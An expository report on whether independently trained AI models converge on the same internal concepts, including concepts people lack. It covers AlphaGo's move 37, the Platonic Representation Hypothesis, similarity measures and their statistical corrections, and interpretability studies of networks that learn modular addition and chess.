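# Whether superhuman or alien concepts converge across AI models

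## What the question is and how agreement between models is measured

An artificial neural network turns every input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, into long lists of numbers that it uses to compute an output. These numbers are the network's *representation* of the input. Researchers often find similar representations in networks that started from different random settings or learned from different data. *Convergence* is the tendency of separately trained models to arrive at the same behaviour, algorithm or representation. Most of the evidence for convergence concerns things people already have words for, such as dogs and wheels. It is much less clear whether models also converge on concepts that people lack. The answer matters to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside AI models, because an explanation found in one model is far more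 useful if it also holds in other models.

The best-known candidate for such a concept comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, so the figure alone does not show that AlphaGo had learned something foreign to people. Go players still talk about move 37, and it raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, would have found the move, and the second is whether anyone can explain what made it good in terms that a player could use in another game.

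A second AlphaGo might well have missed Move 37. The program learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself, and self-play involves chance. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues from how the program works, not from an experiment, that another *training run* (one training of a model from one random starting point, its *seed*) might never have tried such moves and so never have learned their value. In the conference talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim (2023) said that people may be able to explain in retrospect, over pages of detail, what made the move good, but that they do not know how to generalise it.

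### What people know and what machines know

Kim's talk represents what humans know and what a machine knows as two overlapping circles, H and M. Kim places move 37 in "M minus H", the region that only the machine knows. Kim compares knowledge in this region to the Korean word *jeong*, a non-romantic attachment that grows slowly and is a little stronger than liking but weaker than love. A foreigner can understand the word, but only after learning a good deal about Korea. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Kim co-wrote, used the same picture to search for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and to teach them to grandmasters.

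Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They test whether another agent can learn the concept and then do the task better. That agent may be a program, so a concept could pass the test even if only machines can learn it. More loosely, a *concept* is a distinction that a model or a person represents and uses.

The region M minus H contains both superhuman and alien concepts. A *superhuman concept* supports better-than-expert performance, and experts lacked it until someone showed it to them, though they may be able to learn it. An *alien concept* is one that people cannot adequately express even after they have located it inside a model. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) insist on this difference in *Xeno-Interpretability*. People may be able to describe everything a machine does even if it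 outperforms them, pursues goals they did not intend, or produces ideas they would probably never have had. The stronger possibility is that a language model uses distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might then know where a representation is, when it is active and what happens when they alter it, but still be unable to say what it distinguishes.

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many descriptions. If a network has infinitely many internal states, there are uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups, so some divisions have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, but there are still 2^N ways to divide them, and a description of an arbitrary division may be too long for anyone to use. The argument is limited because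 nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network computes. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones.

It is also hard to see how anyone could prove that a concept is alien, rather than just show that attempts to express it have failed so far. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn. If that works, some concepts seem alien today only because people lack words for them.

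### Shared and legible are separate properties

A concept is *legible* if people can describe it in terms they already have. Pierucci and colleagues point out that convergence does not imply legibility, since two independently trained systems could arrive at the same internal distinction even though no human description fits it. One model may also have learned a legible concept that others never encountered. There are therefore four cases, depending on whether a concept is legible and whether models converge on it.

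| | Shared across models | Specific to one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | The difference between cats and dogs, in image models generally | A watermark that appeared only in one model's training pictures |
| **Not legible** | A distinction that many models use and nobody can describe | A distinction that one training run hit upon and nobody can describe |

The bottom row has no concrete examples because any concept that someone could write down would belong in the top row. A superhuman concept starts in the bottom row and moves to the top when people learn it, while an alien concept stays in the bottom row. For concepts in the top left, understanding one model helps researchers understand the next. For those in the bottom left, researchers could find the same concept in many models and still not understand it.

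Researchers usually compare models through *features*, which are components of a representation (a direction, neuron or dimension) that respond to some property of the input. A *shared feature* recurs in separately trained models. A feature is *unmatched* if a comparison method finds no counterpart for it, though one may still exist. A *model-specific* feature has no counterpart in other models, which is much harder to establish.

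### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim about the left-hand column. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training goal, in data, and in whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only by its shadows on a wall. Images and text are like those shadows, and models that learn from either should form similar representations of the world behind them. Huh and colleagues expect the similarity to grow with scale, because the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

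They found that among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks had representations more like one another's. They also found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its representations of captions resembled an image model's representations of the matching pictures.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their hypothesis, which is that different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. This objection seems fair, but the hypothesis can be restated more simply as the claim that models come to resemble each other. Neither version mentions people, so a shared model of reality could contain any number of things that no human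 has a concept for.

### Levels of agreement

Two models can resemble each other in several ways. They agree in behaviour when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and in algorithm when they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two pupils who add up the numbers from 1 to 100 agree in behaviour but not in algorithm if both write 5,050 but one added the numbers in order and the other multiplied 50 by 101. Models can also share single features. Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta neurons" that Dravid and colleagues found in 2023, which are individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of image models. Finally, models can agree in overall geometry, meaning which inputs they place close together and which far apart. Their individual units need not match, because a network can spread the same arrangement over its units in many ways.

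*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which models kept agreeing in function while their internal representations did not align. Similarly, two Go programs that both play move 37 agree in behaviour, but their internal reasons for the move could differ.

In model stitching, experimenters cut two networks at a middle layer and train a simple layer to connect the front of one to the back of the other. If the combined network performs well, the back half can use the front half's output. Lenc and Vedaldi tried this on image models in 2015 and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

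The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* attributes most of the disagreement in this literature to people measuring agreement at different levels and calling each of them "the same". That explains a good part of the disagreement, but some of it is a statistical dispute about how much agreement chance alone would produce.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers compare two models' representations by checking whether inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Comparing the representations number by number isn't useful, because the seventh neuron in one network has no special relation to the seventh in another, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. If f(x) is the list of numbers that a model assigns to input x, the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their lists, which is large when the lists point in the same direction.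 These similarities form a table for each model, called its *kernel*, and researchers check whether the two tables agree. The researcher Ilia Sucholutsky, in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities".

Suppose two models each process the words *cat*, *dog* and *jellyfish*, with these invented results:

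| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| cat and jellyfish | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| dog and jellyfish | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In both models, *cat* and *dog* are each other's nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour of *jellyfish* is *cat* in model A and *dog* in model B. The neighbours match for two of the three items, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 2/3. For larger sets, researchers find the k nearest neighbours of each item in both models, compute the fraction the two models share, and average it over all items.

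The score depends only on which items are closest, so the difference between model A's 0.9 for *cat* and *dog* and model B's 0.6 does not affect it. Unrelated models score k/(n−1) on average by chance, where n is the number of items. That is 1/2 here, so a score of 2/3 is hardly evidence of agreement.

To compare an image model with a language model, experimenters use pictures with captions. The image model ranks the pictures by similarity to a given picture, the language model ranks the captions by similarity to that picture's caption, and the experimenters count how many of the k nearest neighbours the two rankings share. Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10.

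### How much survives correction

Some measures, most commonly centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare one model's whole table of similarities, or kernel, with the other's. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width. If each representation has d numbers and the experiment uses n inputs, the CKA produced by pure noise grows roughly as d/n, which went as high as 8 in the comparisons behind the Platonic hypothesis. The other cause is depth. Researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances for a high score by luck, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Stronger models tend to be wider and deeper, so they would score as more alike even if their representations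 were not.

To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues reassign the captions to pictures at random, recompute the best match over all layers, and repeat this many times. The score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero, and a perfect score stays at 1. Across 204 pairings of an image model with a language model, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are represented near each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, which implies it. They report little evidence for global convergence, but they did not show that there is none.

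In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. They find each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and count the links the two trees share. In the example above, model A links *cat* with *dog* and *cat* with *jellyfish*, while model B links *cat* with *dog* and *dog* with *jellyfish*. The trees share one of their two links, so the score is 1/2.

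After the same correction, all of the same 204 pairings scored above chance on the tree measure, and scores generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave full credit for a common link only if the two models also agreed on its length. At a setting where a 10 per cent difference in length reduces the credit to about 0.39, the average score fell to between 35 and 39 per cent of its former value on both the neighbour and tree measures. The rise with model size also flattened out, which is more telling than the drop because any stricter rule lowers scores. Models therefore seem to agree considerably more on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

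The tree scores may be less "global" than the word suggests. An item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, so at least half of the links in any such tree are nearest-neighbour links. It is therefore not very surprising that the tree scores and the neighbour scores ranked the 204 pairings almost identically (correlation 0.968).

All three studies have a different problem in common, which is that they use the same 1,024 pictures and captions. In a collection that small, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and two models may pick the same ones because nothing closer exists. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one image model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement between models of the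 same kind persisted as the collection grew. Agreement between image and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours was increased to stay at 1 per cent of the collection. This suggests that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

The Wikipedia data is also limited as a way to study concepts that people lack. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. A caption contains what somebody managed to put into words. Two models could conceivably rank captions by a property nobody has named, but an overlap score would not reveal it. The best-known evidence for convergence therefore comes mostly from the top left of the four cases.

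### Whether similar activity means the same thing

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even close agreement between two models on a large and varied collection of inputs would not show what either model represents, or that both represent the same thing. It draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. Either the state means *dog* and is sometimes wrong, or it means *dog, or horse in bad light* and is never wrong. A record of when the state is active fits both readings, and similarity scores are computed only from such records.

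Some philosophical theories tie the content of a state to its function. In the classical version, a state means what evolution selected it to indicate, so the states of AI models would have no content. In Nicholas Shea's version, the function can come from learning and feedback instead, so a trained network's states can have content. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to identify which parts of a model carry the content, how later parts use it, and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

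They also take the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of Fodor's problem. The comparison is loose, because shuffling removes only chance agreement, and the agreement that remains can be real even if its content is undecided. Fodor's objection counts most against the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. It matters less for familiar concepts, because researchers can usually settle a doubtful case with a test, such as showing the model horses in bad light. For a concept that nobody has named, they don't know which test cases would distinguish one interpretation from another.

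To look for a particular concept inside a model, researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple linear predictor that reads the concept from the model's internal activity. Training one for "the king is in check" requires chess positions already labelled for check, so a probe can find only concepts that the researchers already have. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

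A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It needs no labels, and people try to name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues in which such features correlated with a recognisable property of the input but had little effect on what the model computed.

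Researchers also tend to judge a sparse autoencoder by how many of its features they can name, and probes require labels. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that models' internals have looked so familiar so far because these methods mostly find what people can already describe.

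## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence or divergence

The usual tools mostly find concepts that people can already name, so this section covers what theory predicts about the others. Some arguments imply that all good enough models will end up with much the same representations, while others imply that what a model learns depends heavily on chance. Small networks that learn arithmetic can help test both kinds of argument, because researchers can reverse-engineer them almost completely.

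### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues argue first that each task a model has to perform rules out some representations. A model that only has to tell photographs of cats from those of cars could just check for wheels, but that isn't enough if it also has to tell cats from dogs and judge how far away they are. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to an enormous number of such tasks.

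A small model may be unable to compute the best representation, and two small models may fall short of it in different ways. Larger models can compute more functions, so more of them can reach the same optimum. However, a very large model could also fit its training data in needlessly complicated ways, which would make models diverge again. Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, and networks seem to favour simple functions even without one. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen as models get larger.

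These steps are plausible, but they only shrink the set of solutions. Huh and colleagues get from a small set to a single representation by assuming that one best representation exists. If several are tied for best, a larger model can reach any of them, and nothing favors one over another.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether a common task makes models' representations more similar. They studied world models, which predict what an environment will look like after an action. In five simulated environments, they trained predictors of the same design on input from different image networks, which stayed fixed. Between the first and tenth pass through the data, the nearest neighbours in the predictors' representations usually became more alike when the image networks were transformers (the design behind most current language models).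 The predictor that took its input from a ResNet, an older kind of network, remained dissimilar to the others.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. But the ResNet-based model was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, and Huh and colleagues expect weak models to differ from strong ones anyway. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that a common task promotes convergence than it does about what limits convergence.

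### The co-occurrence argument

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what models converge to. They imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and exactly one description. A contrastive learner is a model that trains on pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs that did not. It does this by giving each observation x a list of numbers f(x), so that the inner product of two lists is large when the two observations tend to occur together. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best possible learner satisfies

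⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + c

Here P(a) is how often a occurs overall, P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.

Suppose lightning occurs in 1 per cent of all moments but in 20 per cent of moments close to thunder. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. If kettles occur in 1 per cent of moments whether or not there is thunder, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The learner must therefore make thunder's similarity to lightning about 3 higher than its similarity to kettles, whatever c is. Since every event has one picture and one description, pictures of thunder and lightning occur together exactly as often as the words do. An image model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

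This partly answers the complaint in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because the end point here is a definite table of numbers. Huh and colleagues illustrate it with colours. They built one representation from the colours that occur together in small photographs and others from language models, and all roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception.

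Neither the hypothesis nor the derivation refers to people. The events could be chess positions or chemical reactions, and if two of them occurred together twenty times as often as expected by chance, the learner would add 3 to their similarity whether or not any person had noticed the connection. The argument about tasks also does not depend on who sets them.

However, the derivation implies only that models share an overall geometry, which they can distribute across their units in different ways. Someone who found an unfamiliar feature in one model would still have to look for the matching direction in another.

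### Where Huh and colleagues expect the argument to fail

The derivation requires pictures and descriptions to carry the same information, but in practice they do not. Huh and colleagues ask how language could fully convey a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only up to the information their inputs share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and found that language models agreed more with image models when the captions were longer. This limit probably affects unnamed concepts more than most, since captions seldom convey a property that nobody has a word for.

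Even the agreement on ordinary captions is modest. The best nearest-neighbour overlap between an image model and a language model was 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

They also restrict the argument to systems that perform many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a special-purpose system may use shortcuts unrelated to the wider world. This restriction excludes some of the best candidates for superhuman concepts, which come from programs that only play chess or Go. Two chess programs might still converge because they face the same rules and the same opponents' replies, but the argument from many tasks does not show that they would.

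Finally, models may be alike because of the people who build them. Researchers often aim for systems that reason as humans do, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Both habits could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. So agreement between today's models on human-like representations is weaker evidence about reality than it would be if their builders had different aims.

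### Natural abstractions and alien minds

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar prediction from the observation that little of the detail in a system matters far away from it. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but nearly everything a distant observer can predict about it depends on a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most of the physical world can be summarized this way, that these summaries correspond to the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use roughly the same ones.

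The claim about convergence could be true even if the claim about people is not. Gases had entropy long before physicists formed the concept in the nineteenth century. If there are other such summaries that nobody has found, the hypothesis suggests that capable models would converge on them, and that people might be able to learn them afterwards. In this report's terms, these concepts would be superhuman but not necessarily alien.

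Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was much more pessimistic in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. Even if researchers could understand what the numbers inside GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, represent, he thought they would very likely find something that did not translate well into human thinking. The essay gives no experimental evidence for this claim, which is about whether people could understand an AI's concepts, not whether different AIs would share them.

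*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay, gives three reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts, and they have different implications for convergence:

| Reason | Would models agree with people? | Would models agree with one another? |
|---|---|---|
| There are many ways to divide up the world, and people's needs and brains favour one of them | Probably not | Not unless their design and training favour the same one |
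| Some concepts are more useful than the human ones | Less and less as they improve | Probably, if the same concepts are the most useful for all of them |
| The true structure of the world is very strange | Less and less as they improve | Probably, since they are all learning about one world |

The second and third columns are inferences from the essay's reasons, which concern only the differences between people and machines. They show that Yudkowsky could be right about alien concepts even if Huh and colleagues are right about convergence.

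The same essay predicts different outcomes for different subjects. There may be no better way to sort dogs and tables than by the properties people already use, so even a very advanced system would probably keep something close to the human concepts. It is less likely to keep human concepts in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing them. The essay also discusses concepts that exist only for some purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would think of without chess. It is less clear that minds in general would be drawn to such concepts, but two systems that both have to play chess share the same purpose and so may both form the concept of a pawn.

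### Equally good features and limited capacity

The simplest argument for divergence is that a model may have room for only some of the features that would help it. Suppose K features are equally useful and each model keeps m of them at random. Each feature in one model then has a probability of m/K of being in another, so two models share an average of m/K of their features. If K is 1,000, models that keep 100 features each share 10 per cent of them on average, while models that keep 900 share 90 per cent. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that larger models are more likely to converge.

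More realistically, some features are much more useful than others. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are so useful that every model keeps them, and each model fills its other 50 places at random from the remaining 950. Two models then share all 50 essential features but only about 5 per cent of their other features, so their overall agreement is about 53 per cent. Measurements of overall similarity could therefore look encouraging even if models shared few of their rarer features.

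A feature found in one model but not in a second may still appear in others. If a feature has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any given model, it has a 65 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of ten.

This argument depends on the assumption that the features are equally useful and that chance decides which ones a model keeps. If the 1,000 features had a clear order of usefulness, every model would keep the same top 100. Limited capacity therefore causes divergence only when features are tied in usefulness, or close enough that randomness in training can change which ones are kept.

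Scarce data also causes models to diverge. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared the representations of common English words in large language models and in models built to represent text. The models disagreed more about rarer words, and the disagreement grew roughly with the inverse square root of word frequency, as sampling error does with sample size. By this rule, a word a hundred times rarer has ten times the noise.

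Bangachev and colleagues explain the agreement by supposing that each object has a short list of attributes, which is the same for every model. For example, a lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit. Models differ in how much weight they give each attribute, which direction they use for it, and how much noise they add. If the noise is small, objects that share many attributes are close together in every model, but the exact distances differ. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that models agree more on local neighbourhoods than on global geometry.

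On this account, the features most likely to differ across models are those that seldom help, including rare ones that people understand well, such as the meaning of an obscure legal term. The account gives no reason to expect models to differ on a chess pattern that has no name but occurs in half of all games. More data should reduce the noise, and larger models should have room for more features, but neither change would make models converge where alternatives are equally good.

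### What the counting argument shows

Pierucci and colleagues argue by counting that a network's states can be divided in more ways than anyone can describe. For example, ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states, which can be divided in 2^1,024 ways, a number with more than 300 digits. Fewer than 2^1,000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so these cover less than one division in 16 million. Nearly all the other divisions have no description much shorter than a list of which states belong to which group.

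However, a trained network does not draw its distinctions from this pool at random. Suppose that one neuron in the next layer becomes active when a weighted sum of the ten exceeds some threshold. Ten weights and a threshold, at 16 binary digits each, take 176 digits to write down. Every distinction the neuron can make therefore has a description of 176 digits, which rules out the vast majority of the pool. The same kind of limit applies to the whole network, because its weights are a finite description of everything it computes.

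A person could read those eleven numbers and still have no idea what the neuron was for. Counting strings does not measure this kind of failure, which is the kind that matters for alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, whether or not the functions make sense to people. These theorems show what a network could compute with suitable weights, but not which weights training finds.

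The counting argument thus allows for alien concepts without making them likely. It also does not support convergence on them, since two models that picked divisions at random would almost never pick the same one. If separately trained models did share a feature that nobody could describe, the cause would have to be something they had in common, such as their data, task or design.

### Networks that add by turning

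Researchers can see how these considerations apply in small networks, where they can check the answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They showed the network 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised these and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get almost all of the others right.

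The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, but with steps that go round the circle many times. The number of complete turns that all 113 steps make is the *frequency* k, so each step turns through k × 360/113 degrees. For k = 14, one step is about 44.6 degrees. The sum 100 + 50 then works as follows:

1. The network represents 100 as a turn of 140.2 degrees and 50 as a turn of 70.1 degrees, after removing complete turns. It stores each as a sine and a cosine.
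2. It combines them with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for the sine. The result represents a turn of 210.3 degrees.
3. It scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this result. The number 37 also sits at 210.3 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

A single circle is not very reliable because other numbers lie close to the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the next number up, 38, scores about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

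Nanda and colleagues had not expected such regular waves in the network's activity, and no one would teach addition this way. But the method uses only school trigonometry, so it shows that a network can reach a familiar result in an unexpected way, not that it has a concept people lack. The researchers found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the network's depth, the prime number and the amount of training data, so the networks converged on an algorithm that nobody had designed.

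By contrast, none of the 56 possible frequencies is better for the task than the others, because 113 is prime and relabelling the numbers can therefore turn any frequency into any other. This is a real case of the equally useful features in the illustration above. If two networks each picked five frequencies at random, they would share on average 5/56 of them, or about 9 per cent.

Their geometry would differ as well. A network that used only frequency 14 would place 0 next to 8 and 105, while one that used only frequency 35 would place it next to 42 and 71. Comparing nearest neighbours would not reveal that the two networks do the same thing. Extra tasks could help the networks converge, as Huh and colleagues' argument predicts. If the networks also had to identify the larger of two numbers, relabelling would no longer be harmless and some frequencies might work better than others.

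### From addition to shuffling

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this work to other *groups*. A group is a collection of operations that can follow one another, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network takes two shuffles as input and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Mathematicians have long known how to assign a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs and multiply them. For each candidate answer, they then multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that candidate and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest for the right answer, because the matrices then cancel out. Rotations are the matrices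 for modular addition, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case of this one.

Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of this algorithm, although its ingredients were standard mathematics. For any group there are several suitable sets of matrices. The simplest set for shuffles assigns +1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The network they examined most closely used this set and a set of 4 × 4 matrices, which together explained 85 per cent of the variation in its outputs. Networks from other training runs used different sets, and differed in how many they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality holds, meaning that networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, but that strong universality, in which every similarly trained model has the same features,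 does not.

Stander and colleagues later challenged this account of the algorithm. They took apart networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and reported a different mechanism based on *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, like the sets of whole numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. Researchers thus disagreed about what even tiny networks were doing on a task that mathematicians understand completely, so claims that two large models share an algorithm deserve at least as much caution.

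### One algorithm or two

The main challenge on modular addition came from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and reported that closely related networks use a different one, the Pizza.

The sum 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock face shows the difference. Measured clockwise from 12, the 10 is at 300 degrees and the 3 is at 90. The Clock adds these to get 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The Pizza instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between the 10 and the 3, which is inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint for 12 + 1 is in the same direction, and the one for 6 + 7 is in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

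The Pizza has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each input gets. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock, and those with fixed, uniform attention seemed to use the Pizza. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other, at a point that depended on their width. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in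 clean circles. Some of the rest arranged them in lines or looping curves that Zhong and colleagues left for others to analyse.

Two later studies found more agreement. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that all these networks follow one general plan, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining circles of different frequencies narrows the candidates to one.

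McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few random frequencies are enough for modular addition. By their formula, addition modulo 113 needs six frequencies to have a 90 per cent probability that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. The algorithm that the networks share therefore works with an arbitrary choice of frequencies.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the Clock and the Pizza using trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the combined activity of first-layer neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. Zhong and colleagues had considered it typical of the Pizza that the network's response depends on how far apart the two inputs are, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same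 dependence in Clock networks. Across hundreds of training runs, they found the two kinds almost indistinguishable, and they concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Networks of one other design, which receive the two numbers side by side, learned a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as cases of the same solution. That is reasonable, but whether the networks count as having converged depends a lot on the level of description. They have the same general algorithm and closely related shapes, but usually different frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also acknowledge that the finding is limited to modular addition.

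Research on modular multiplication suggests that a feature can look alien because of how it is analysed. Networks trained on this task seemed to use all frequencies at once, which earlier researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because multiplication had been analysed with waves suited to addition, and only a few frequencies matter when the waves are suited to multiplication.

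The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6. To multiply 6 by 4, which are 3^3 and 3^4, we add the exponents to get 3^7. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals 3^1, or 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. The features had looked illegible only because researchers were using the wrong one of two existing mathematical tools. In a subject where nobody has yet invented the right tool, similar features could look alien for much longer.

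## Human concepts in AlphaZero, and where its training runs disagree

Chess players have spent centuries building a vocabulary for their game, and programmers have turned much of it into formulas. Researchers can use these formulas to check how much of what a chess network has learned matches human concepts. AlphaZero, the program that Schut and colleagues later searched for new ideas, is especially suitable because it was trained without human games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that this rules out the simplest explanation for human concepts in a network, that it learned them from human data.

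### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, spending more time on moves the network gives a high probability and on moves that lead to positions with a high value. AlphaZero then chooses its move based on how many times the search visited each one.

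The network starts with random weights, so at first it gives all moves about the same probability. AlphaZero plays games against itself, running a search of 800 simulations before each move, and the network trains to predict both the search's choices and the final results. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and gives it better choices to learn from. Random noise in these games makes AlphaZero try a wider range of moves. People supply the rules of chess and the design of the network, but nothing in the training rewards AlphaZero for playing like a person.

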